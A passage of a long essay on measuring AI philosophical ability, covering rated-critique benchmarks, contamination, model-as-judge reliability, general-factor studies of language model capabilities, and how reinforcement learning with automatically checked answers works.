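| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 ± 0.022 | 0.135 ± 0.021 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 ± 0.022 | 0.138 ± 0.020 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.142 ± 0.017 | 0.149 ± 0.021 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 ± 0.022 | 0.141 ± 0.022 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 ± 0.024 | 0.150 ± 0.020 |

Error was lower with thinking in six pairs and higher in three, and it fell by about 0.001 on average. The confidence intervals are wide compared with these differences, so thinking could still have a modest benefit or harm. Each interval also describes only one model's score. Since both versions judged the same critiques, comparing their errors on each critique might reveal an effect that the separate intervals don't show.

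The comparison is also narrower than it sounds, because the standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without "thinking" wrote out some reasoning before giving a mark. Adding the longer, specially trained kind of reasoning made little difference.

All of these models date from August 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them. The finding about thinking is therefore evidence about one generation of training methods, and it may not hold for the models of late 2026.

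### Style cues and a single main rater

The researchers warn that a model could do well on their dataset in meaningless ways. The critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a judge could lower its error simply by marking down anything that sounds like a chatbot. The raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess, so the same cue may have affected their marks.

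This is a problem of construct validity, which psychologists have standard ways to check. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The scores for philosophical judgement agree with general rankings of models, which suggests they aren't just noise. But they would also agree if the dataset measured careful reading or the ability to recognise clumsy prose, since better models do those better too. A stronger check would be to rewrite good and bad critiques in the same style and see whether the models could still tell them apart.

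The other warning is that the ratings are subjective. Emery Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the ranking scores compare models with Cooper's ratings alone. Relying on one rater usually matters little, but sometimes it matters a lot. One text in the dataset argues that a lack of money doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. A critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A model whose rating was close to those three would have received a worse score.

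To find out how deep such disagreements go, the researchers had several people rate the same 52 critiques separately and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. Most large disagreements shrank to a gap of 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. People usually disagreed because they had read the text or the critique differently, and differences in philosophical intuition mattered much less. This supports the idea that people agree more easily on arguments than on conclusions. But the raters were a small group who knew one another's work, and the researchers accept that other raters might have agreed less.

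The same exercise shows roughly how much room for improvement the test leaves. On the second measure, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the group's final average, and GPT-5's were 0.169 from it. After Cooper rechecked the ratings, the distance fell to 0.077. Cooper and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that the dataset was not saturated but that the best models were getting close to expert performance. A model only moderately better than GPT-5 could match the consensus as well as an expert's first attempt does. After that, a still better model might show no gain when scored against one expert's unchecked ratings, and might even lose points where it was right and the expert was wrong. Cooper and colleagues therefore planned to add harder arguments and more double-checking.

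Even a perfect dataset of this kind would measure only how well a system judges arguments. Weinberg points to another study, which Daily Nous covered on September 25, 2026, as an effort to measure whether AI can produce philosophical research. Research requires both good judgement and finding a question worth answering, so a good score on the rated critiques is at best partial evidence that a system can do research.

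### Questions with an answer key

We can avoid some of the trouble with raters by asking only questions that have agreed answers. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has many of these. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because people who do that nearly always get the million dollars.

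In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. They score questions that have a correct answer, such as "What does evidential decision theory recommend?", separately from questions that have no agreed answer, such as "What should you do?", and treat only answers to the first kind as evidence of ability. A model that answers these well understands the theories and can apply them, which is a real philosophical skill, but it is closer to explaining positions than to finding out which position is true.

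Causation allows a similar test. Philosophers who study it draw neuron diagrams, in which circles stand for neurons and arrows for the signals between them. Suppose neuron A fires and makes neuron E fire, while also blocking neuron B, which would otherwise have made E fire. A test can check whether a model correctly works out which neurons fire, and whether E would have fired without A (it would, because of B). Most philosophers would also say that A caused E, even though E didn't depend on A, so such cases are a problem for the theory that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. With more complicated diagrams, philosophers disagree about what caused what. If a test has an answer key for those diagrams too, it partly measures whether the model's answers fit the test writer's theory of causation.

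In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Their benchmark, LePhilBench, uses US Supreme Court cases that have one majority opinion and one dissenting opinion. In one task, a model reads the opinions and classifies them on fourteen questions of legal philosophy, such as whether they lean towards natural law, which ties law to morality, or legal positivism, which separates the two. Three annotators with legal training did the same task. Any two of them agreed 69% of the time, which is moderate agreement after accounting for chance. The best models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, and the same questions were easy for both.

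In the other task, the model gets the facts of a case, the legal question and a profile of a judge's philosophy without the judge's name, and predicts whether the judge answered yes or no. The answer key is reliable here because it records the judge's actual answer. Each case appears once with a majority opinion and once with a dissent, so a model with no profile would be right exactly 50% of the time. With profiles, the models averaged 62%. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 71%, and Claude Opus 5 got 65%.

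Zheng and colleagues argue that because the judge's name is hidden, a correct prediction can be attributed to reasoning about the profile. But the models could still recognize the case. Without any profile, they picked the majority's answer 91% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 picked it 97% of the time. Legal skill does not easily explain this, since the justices themselves were split in every case. The simplest explanation is that the models had memorized the outcomes, since the cases were all decided between 2005 and 2025 and people have written about them at length. Even with a dissenting judge's profile, the models predicted the dissent correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The score may partly measure how easily a model can set aside an outcome it has memorized.

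### Contamination

This is an example of contamination, in which a model's training text included the test material or the answers. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for a benchmark score to show a wider ability: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts the benchmark is supposed to test. Outsiders often can't check the first condition, because they don't know what was in the training text.

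Philosophy is especially prone to this problem because the classic arguments and standard objections appear in thousands of books, lecture notes and student essays. A model that raises a good objection to utilitarianism may be recalling it. Many of the positions in the rated dataset also come from published books and blogs. The expert ratings were new when the researchers tested their models, but later models may have trained on them.

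One remedy is to keep making new questions. *ArgGYM* (2026) tests defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. For example, we conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. A program generates the problems and verifies the answers. The benchmark has a fixed set of 1,440 problems, but anyone can use the released code to generate more of the same kind, which a model cannot solve just by having memorised the old ones.

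The drawback of generated puzzles is that a program can verify an answer only if the puzzle states which considerations outrank which. In ordinary philosophical argument, people usually disagree about that ranking. Nobody disputes that if a right to choose one's neighbours outweighs equality, then a plan to relocate households by force is wrong. The dataset of rated critiques contains an objection along these lines to compulsory ethnic mixing, and four raters gave it overall marks of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. A generated puzzle would have to state how much weight the right carries, which would remove the part the raters found hard.

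### Opinions are not skills

Some philosophy tests for AI models record the models' views and don't measure their ability. In Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn describes giving AI models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asks philosophers for their views on the main questions of the field. The results can show whether a model leans towards physicalism about the mind, but not whether it is any good at philosophy, because excellent philosophers hold opposite views on nearly every question in the survey and a model could repeat the name of a position without being able to reason about it.

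According to The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals how frontier AI models diverge on ethical dilemmas*, Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench puts models in 100 everyday scenarios to test whether they favour duties or outcomes. In one, a sales executive wants confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would violate a duty. This is useful to know before deploying the model, but the score doesn't reflect how well the model reasons, since it could refuse for a bad reason or comply after weighing the question carefully.

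Opinions can still correlate with skill. In the decision-theory dataset, more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory. Better reasoning might lead to that view, or the companies with the best models might happen to train them on similar text, and we can't determine which from the correlation alone. It would be a mistake to treat agreement with evidential decision theory as a sign of ability, since a weak model could agree with it for no reason.

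### Who does the grading?

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers have models do the grading instead. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score how well nine models defended their reasoning on 200 dilemmas. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time about whether a defence had failed on any criterion, and people reviewed the 352 disagreements.

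This level of agreement is no better than chance, because failures were rare. Two judges who each failed about 5.5% of the defences at random would agree just as often. Most of the models also had failure rates close to zero, so failure counts barely distinguished them, and the researchers compared average scores instead, which did vary. If both judges overlook the same kind of mistake, they will still agree, so human reviewers who check only disagreements will miss it too.

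A model that compares two arguments may also prefer whichever it reads first. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about its moral arguments. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Other tests that use models as judges should do the same. But a judge that prefers the same argument in both orders may still be wrong, as Opus 4 would be if it consistently favoured the bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument.

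The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading models marked more than 750 undergraduate essays. They gave the same degree class as the human markers only about half the time, and often misjudged the best and worst essays. The researchers say the models reward "style over substance". If models have the same weakness when they grade philosophy, they will overrate fluent but mediocre work and fail to recognise the exceptional essays, which would be the best evidence of what future systems will be able to do.

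Human graders have their own biases, and the most obvious is against AI. A philosopher who believes that machines can't understand anything may read a vague sentence as empty if a machine wrote it, but as suggestive if a colleague did. Other graders may praise a machine for work they would think ordinary from a student. A clean test would give different readers the same essay, tell half of them that an AI wrote it, and compare the marks. Hiding the author doesn't stop readers from suspecting that an AI wrote the essay, because they often recognise the style.

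In a Stanford experiment, sixteen US law professors rated short answers to questions about contract law without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated the AI's answers above those of other professors (University of Copenhagen, *Law Professors prefer AI*, 2026). Contract law requires a good deal of judgement, but a short answer to a student's question needs less originality than a philosophy paper.

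### Three years with the same philosophers

The three-year study of philosophers' attitudes also included blind grading, and the results are hard to reconcile with what the participants said in interviews. For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students in 2023, including three undergraduates. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best distinguish a human from an AI. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one randomly chosen question, and a current OpenAI model answered all the questions. The participants then rated the anonymous answers from 1 to 5, using criteria they had drawn up together.

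| Year | Model | Average score for AI | Average score for professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI's answers scored higher than the professors' on every criterion, by 4.4 to 3.9 on rigour of argument, 4.1 to 3.7 on philosophical depth, and 3.8 to 3.6 on originality. Yet in the interviews the same people denied that the AI could do real philosophy. In 2023 one of them had dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most found it useful for routine tasks such as collecting definitions. In 2025 they argued that it lacked understanding, a body, and any philosophical problems of its own.

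We should treat these numbers with caution because the sample was tiny, a few participants dropped out, and the preprint reports no significance tests. The professors received only 40 yuan a year, so they may not have done their best work. Short answers to set questions also suit a chatbot better than a long paper would. The AI's score rose by 0.90 in the first year and by 0.60 in the second, although Meng and colleagues describe its progress as accelerating.

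Still, the participants' stated beliefs about AI did not change in line with their own ratings of its work. The published version of the study, which Weinberg quotes, calls this "a failure of expectation calibration." Weinberg suggests that the participants may have defensively raised the standard AI had to meet, thought harder about what philosophy is, or done a little of both.

A critic whose standard keeps rising can overlook steady progress. Suppose a system's work deserves a score of 3 one year, 4 the next and 5 the year after, while the score a critic requires for real philosophy rises from 3.5 to 4.5 to 5.5. The critic will sincerely judge the work "not good enough" every year.

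The philosophers could reply that their earlier standard was too crude. In 2023 they had good reason to treat a clear, accurate and well-organised answer as a sign of understanding, because until then almost nobody could write one without understanding the subject. Once a program could, the sign was no longer reliable, and it made sense to look for better ones. Similarly, a teacher who discovers that students can pass an exam by memorising the textbook is right to change the exam, and it would be unfair to accuse the teacher of resenting the students' success.

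I think this reply is right about some of the new standards and wrong about others. One participant attacked a model's argument for free will by trying to derive an absurd conclusion from it, and complained that the model only repeated itself or brought in an irrelevant theory. Revising a position under pressure is a real philosophical skill, and a blind rating of a single written answer doesn't measure it. A later model might have it, and we could find out by repeating the attack. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21 professional philosophers gave partly similar reasons for not finding models useful, including a lack of memory and consistency, which researchers can also test. But if the objection is that a machine has no body and so has no real philosophical problems, nothing the machine writes could answer it. That may be a good point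 about what philosophy is for, but it doesn't help us predict how good the writing will be.

The blind scores also suggest that the participants became stricter mainly in how they talked about AI. The same eleven professors wrote the human answers throughout, and their average score rose from 3.45 to 3.91. If the participants had become harsher graders, we would expect that score to fall, unless the questions became easier or the professors tried harder. Mixing some of GPT-3.5's 2023 answers into the 2025 set would have helped to settle this, because the participants would have graded old and new answers by the same standard.

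## Does skill in philosophy reveal how capable a system is in general?

If all we know about a model is that it judges philosophical arguments well, we might guess that it can also program or plan an experiment. Guesses like this work fairly well for people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They and other researchers have applied Spearman's approach to language models and mostly found a stronger pattern.

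### One ability behind many scores

The simplest statistical model of this pattern assumes that a single general ability affects every score:

score = loading × general ability + a part specific to the test

The loading measures how strongly general ability affects scores on the test. The specific part covers luck and the skills that only this test needs. The model assumes that the specific part is unrelated to general ability and to the specific parts of other tests. If we put scores and ability on a scale where the average system is at 0 and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 1, the loading is also the correlation between test scores and general ability. Its square is the share of the variation in scores that general ability accounts for. With a loading of 0.7, general ability accounts for 49% of the variation and the specific part for the other 51%.

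Suppose, under this model, that the philosophy test has a loading of 0.7 and ability follows a bell curve. Our uncertainty about a system's general ability has a standard deviation of 1 before the test and √(1 − 0.49), or 0.71, after one score. If the system scores 2 standard deviations above average, our best estimate of its general ability is 1.4, because part of the high score is probably specific to philosophy. The 95% range runs from 0 to 2.8, so we can be fairly confident that the system is above average, but not about how far above.

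Now suppose that the model had already taken ten other tests with the same loading. After *n* such tests, the remaining uncertainty is

1 / √(1 + *n* × 0.49/0.51)

With ten tests this comes to 0.307, and adding philosophy as the eleventh reduces it only to 0.294. Even if the philosophy score were one standard deviation above what the ten tests predicted, we would raise our estimate of general ability by only about 0.12. With no other tests, a score one standard deviation above average would raise it by 0.7.

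A philosophy score is therefore informative about general ability mainly when we know little else about a system. It adds little for most major models, because developers publish many other scores on the day of release. Google's table for Gemini 3, for example, covered nineteen benchmarks. Philosophy is more useful when the other tests are saturated, or when their scores are missing or untrustworthy, as when a company shows the public an essay by an unreleased model.

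Even if the ten tests revealed a system's general ability exactly, our uncertainty about its philosophy score would still be 0.71, because 51% of the variation in that score is specific to the philosophy test. Some of that variation is luck, but the rest is philosophical skill that, under this statistical model, no amount of testing in mathematics and programming would reveal.

The example also assumes a reasonably reliable test. A single published essay is much less reliable, so its loading is probably much lower. With a loading of 0.3, one essay would reduce our uncertainty about general ability from 1 to 0.95.

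### How strong is the general factor in language models?

Ilić and Gignac took test scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and removed those that were too similar to one another to count as independent cases, which left 591 with scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in human samples, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81.

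Part of the difference from humans may come from the length of the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them far more questions, and longer tests are less noisy. The typical test in this study had about 300 questions. Among tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure.

A newer study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The study treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, because they measure much the same thing and so provide less information than ten tests should.

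Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different result with 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. But a model that was strong on one factor still tended to be strong on the others. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

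Some researchers use the pattern to make predictions. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a few underlying abilities link the computing power used to train a model to its performance on complex tasks. It estimates those abilities from standard benchmarks, so it can compare models from different developers even though they differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computing.

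### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, goes furthest in treating capability as one quantity. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Few models have been tested on all of them, so the index relies on overlaps. If several models were tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, Epoch can use their results to work out how much harder the second is, and then compare a model tested only on the first with one tested only on the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale. The method resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

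The index can also be converted back into an expected score on each benchmark, using an S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to the scores of real models. On some benchmarks the curve is so steep that a small rise in the index takes models from failing most questions to passing most of them. The same gain in general capability can therefore look like a breakthrough on one benchmark and barely show on another where the curve is more gradual.

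A single number can summarize a model's capabilities fairly well because benchmarks rank models in similar orders. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank on a programming test predicts its rank on another kind of test nearly as well as its rank on another programming test.

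In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much variation as possible, accounts for about half of the total variation. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are better than their general level predicts at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer or building a factory in a video game, and worse than predicted at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest.

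| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |

The percentages depend on which tests and models the researchers chose, so they don't measure a fixed property of AI. Epoch's figure is probably lower partly because its benchmarks include video, games and computer use, while Ilić and Gignac's tests are all written questions. The general factor Ilić and Gignac found therefore covers only performance on written tests.

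### Old and new models in the same sample

The choice of models matters just as much. In a group of children aged 3 to 15, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among ten-year-olds the correlation nearly disappears. Release date has a similar effect among language models, so a sample that runs from 2020 to 2026 will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Epoch AI warns about this in its own data, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

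Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated the size of the effect using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. One component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected for each model's release date on each benchmark, the component's share fell to 77% and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Mixing old and new models therefore makes the general factor look stronger, but release dates explain only part of it.

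Krakauer also argues that models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, one component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a change. As further evidence, Krakauer removed the general factor from the five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. This is weak evidence that models trade one ability against another, because removing the factor from five tests with nearly equal loadings, as these had, forces the average to about −0.25 whether or not there are trade-offs.

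Release dates also affect the evidence from philosophy. The ratings of philosophical arguments ranked models in roughly the same order as general tests did, but those models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Much of that agreement would arise because newer models tend to do better on both. It would be more useful to know whether philosophy scores can identify the stronger of two models released in the same month, which would require testing many models of about the same age.

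### Why is there a general factor at all?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

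In a deep world, an improvement in philosophy suggests that the underlying ability has improved, so we should expect better results elsewhere. In a contingent world, philosophy improves if someone works on it. Few customers pay for better metaphysics, so philosophy might fall behind while programming improves quickly, and we could infer little about the system's other abilities from a poor philosophy score.

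Epoch regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic worked on making its models good agents for programming, but this did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch suggests that a better test would be an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. If models did well on it in line with their general capability, although no developer had worked on it, that would support the deep view. Philosophical judgement is a reasonable candidate because developers have less reason to train for it than for programming. To avoid contamination, though, researchers would have to use new arguments, not just new questions about old ones.

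### A strong factor can hide large gaps

A system can be much better at some tasks than others even when a strong general factor explains most of the differences between systems. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 95 out of 100 on philosophy, and 10, 15 and 20 on reading diagrams. Ranking them by philosophy score also ranks them correctly on diagrams, and a single factor accounts for nearly all the variation between them, but the model that scores 95 on philosophy still misreads four diagrams out of five.

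This is why we can't infer that a system that writes philosophy like a professor can do most of what a professor can. The inference works for people because anyone who can write a philosophy paper can almost certainly also recognise a face, pour tea and find the lecture hall. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that tasks that are hard for people were often easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers could already play decent draughts and solve problems from intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. We find seeing easy only because our brains are so well adapted to it.

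If Moravec was right, philosophy is a poor test of abilities that people find easy, such as moving around a room without bumping into tables. Philosophy is abstract, recent in evolutionary terms and hard for humans, so machines should do well at it early.

Current models still show some of this pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated runs and on closely related versions of the same task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

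These results partly reflect how the tests were designed. A model that gets each of four questions right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right only 89% of the time, so a good part of the drop comes from requiring repeated success. Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting prompts from ones that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so the benchmark contains more hard cases than everyday use would. Some apparent failures of vision may also come from questions that were not specific enough, as many did during the preparation of *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception. Still, a person who could write a publishable philosophy article would be unlikely to miscount the mugs.

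Large gaps also appear within a single line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate between August and mid-October was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both kinds of task are part of AI research at one company, and they are surely more like each other than like ethics. If the success rate on one is such a poor guide to the success rate on the other, we can't expect to learn either rate from an ethics essay.

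The gap may be partly due to which tasks researchers chose to give the agents. For example, they may delegate routine monitoring work but only the more awkward work on serving code, or the reverse. OpenAI similarly notes that the tasks researchers delegate may have changed between March and October, which could affect its comparisons over time.

### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has a more basic objection to inferring general ability from test scores. In Krakauer's summary, Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without giving the system any general capacity to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns to do new things. By that measure, a student who learned chess from a few games is more intelligent than a program that needed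 millions of games to reach the same level.

Because of this possibility, Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their general factor "intelligence". They give the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued at the time that Watson's builders had designed it for that quiz and that it would probably do badly on reasoning tests. He proposed giving such systems new intelligence tests written by experts, without letting the builders add data or algorithms after seeing the questions.

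A language model's skill in philosophy could be partly like Watson's skill at quizzes, if it mostly recombines arguments from its training text. Researchers could apply Detterman's idea by inventing a moral theory with its own technical terms, explaining it in two pages, and asking a model for the best objection to it. They could then measure how much worse the model does than on a familiar theory such as utilitarianism, and how many worked examples it needs to close the gap. A small gap would be better evidence of general ability than a brilliant essay on a standard topic.

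Skill still matters for forecasts under Chollet's distinction. If developers can use training data to produce skill in nearly every economically important task, future systems may be very capable in practice even if they learn inefficiently. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this approach, but expects that in a contingent world developers would have to pay for each improvement separately. If a philosophy score reflects skill produced this way, it is evidence about the training data. We can infer much from the score about tasks for which nobody has collected data only if it reflects learning ability.

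### Abilities that philosophy tests leave out

Nearly all philosophy tests consist of reading and writing text, so they don't measure perception. A model that can't see can still discuss whether we see objects directly or only our own sensations. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests covered spatial ability either, which is one reason they don't call their factor "general intelligence". They also accept that using such similar tests may have inflated the factor.

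Most philosophy tests are also short. Many important jobs take hours or weeks and require a system to keep track of its aim, notice its mistakes and recover from them. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A 10,000-word philosophy paper is a longer task, and editors' complaints about forgotten formalisms suggest that length is a problem there too. But a paper stays on the page while the author works on it, whereas in an experiment or a large software project, an early mistake can change the situation in ways the system doesn't notice until much later.

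Tool use is another omission. An agent has to choose a tool, give it the right input, read the result and try something else when it fails. Philosophers do some of this when they search the literature, but a test that supplies the text and asks for an objection requires none of it. Models might therefore rank differently on philosophy than on practical tasks. GPT-5 had the lowest error of any model on the rated arguments, yet it came last on Epoch's Claude component. That component measures only what remains after accounting for general capability, so GPT-5 was probably worse at using a computer than its other scores would suggest, though not necessarily bad at it.

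Physical action is the capability furthest from philosophy. Repairing a boiler takes balance, touch and a sense of how much force a rusty valve will stand. Some robots now use language models to plan their actions, and a model that reasons better may plan better. But no essay the model writes could show whether the robot's hand can turn the valve.

### Does philosophy require unusually broad reasoning?

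Someone who values philosophy as a test could reply that the subject covers more than its format suggests. A paper on free will may draw on physics, neuroscience, criminal law and logic. Its author has no standard method to follow and has to decide which considerations matter before weighing them. On this view, philosophy requires so many abilities at once that success in it is better evidence of general ability than success in a narrower field.

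If so, philosophy tests should have especially high loadings on the general factor, which we can roughly check with Ilić and Gignac's data. One of their 12 scores combines multiple-choice questions on philosophy, business ethics and international law. Their published figures give it an average correlation of 0.83 with the other 11 scores. A score for medical genetics, clinical knowledge, ageing and human sexuality has the same average, and one for general facts, marketing and computer security has an average of 0.82. The philosophy and marketing scores correlate at 0.99 with each other, so in this sample a forecaster who already had the marketing score would have learned almost nothing more from the philosophy score. A mathematics score that combines statistics, algebra and econometrics had the highest loading, 0.96.

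This counts against the claim that philosophy questions of any kind are special, but it only partly tests the defence. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge of what philosophers have said, while the defence is about constructing and judging arguments. The questions on law and business may also have obscured anything distinctive about the philosophy questions. In a fairer test, experts would rate philosophical arguments from a few dozen models of similar age, without knowing which model wrote each one. Researchers would then check whether those ratings predict success on unfamiliar tasks better than an equally reliable mathematics test does.

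The defence also conflates breadth of subject with breadth of ability. Writing an essay that discusses physics, law and neuroscience takes much the same ability to read and write arguments in each part. It does not require the author to run an experiment or question a witness.

On this defence, where philosophy requires several abilities together, a success should raise our estimate of a system's general ability by more than a failure lowers it. Suppose a good paper requires a model to know the literature, spot fallacies and keep a long argument consistent. Writing one without help suggests that the model has all three abilities, provided it couldn't have succeeded by recalling someone else's paper. A bad paper shows only that at least one ability is missing, and the model may be excellent at the others.

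A more promising defence is that philosophy tests the judgement needed for other work that is hard to mark, such as policy advice. Most benchmarks leave out such work. The benchmarks that dominate Epoch AI's first component test science, mathematics, programming, puzzles and games, where a program can usually mark the answer. Epoch cautions that progress on tasks harder to verify may not have sped up as much as progress on its measures.

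Suppose, in the same invented example, that we want to predict how well a model gives policy advice, and that policy advice and philosophy both have a loading of 0.7 on general ability. The ten other scores we already have leave an uncertainty of 0.746 about the quality of the advice. If policy advice and philosophy have nothing else in common, adding a philosophy score reduces this only to 0.743. But if they also share an ability to judge open questions, which is independent of general ability, and both have a loading of 0.4 on it, the philosophy score reduces the uncertainty to 0.693, an improvement about twenty times as large.

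The value of a philosophy test to someone who already has general scores therefore depends mostly on whether this shared ability exists and how large it is. The batteries that Krakauer and Ilić and Gignac used can't settle this, because they contain only questions with checkable answers. Researchers could find out by having experts rate the same models on philosophical arguments, policy advice and research plans. If these ratings correlated more strongly than general scores predict, philosophy would be a useful guide to the other two, though still a poor guide to tasks involving coffee mugs or boilers.

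## Does training on problems with checkable answers improve philosophy too?

Few philosophical tasks have checkable answers, so training on tasks that do can improve a model's philosophy only through transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

### How training with an automatic check works

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better programs. One training problem asks for a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. It comes with tests: the program should answer yes for 2024 and 2000, and no for 2023 and 1900. Training then goes roughly like this:

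1. The model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A computer runs each attempt on the tests. An attempt that passes them all gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It changes the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become a little more probable, and those in below-average attempts a little less.
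5. It repeats this with thousands of other problems.

A common version of step 3 gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the problems have to be hard, but not so hard that the model never solves them.

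A model trained on problems with checkable answers doesn't have to be shown how to solve them. If attempts that go back and check a step succeed more often, the model will learn to check its steps more often. General habits like this one might improve its philosophy too, since checking a step seems as useful in an essay on free will as in a program.

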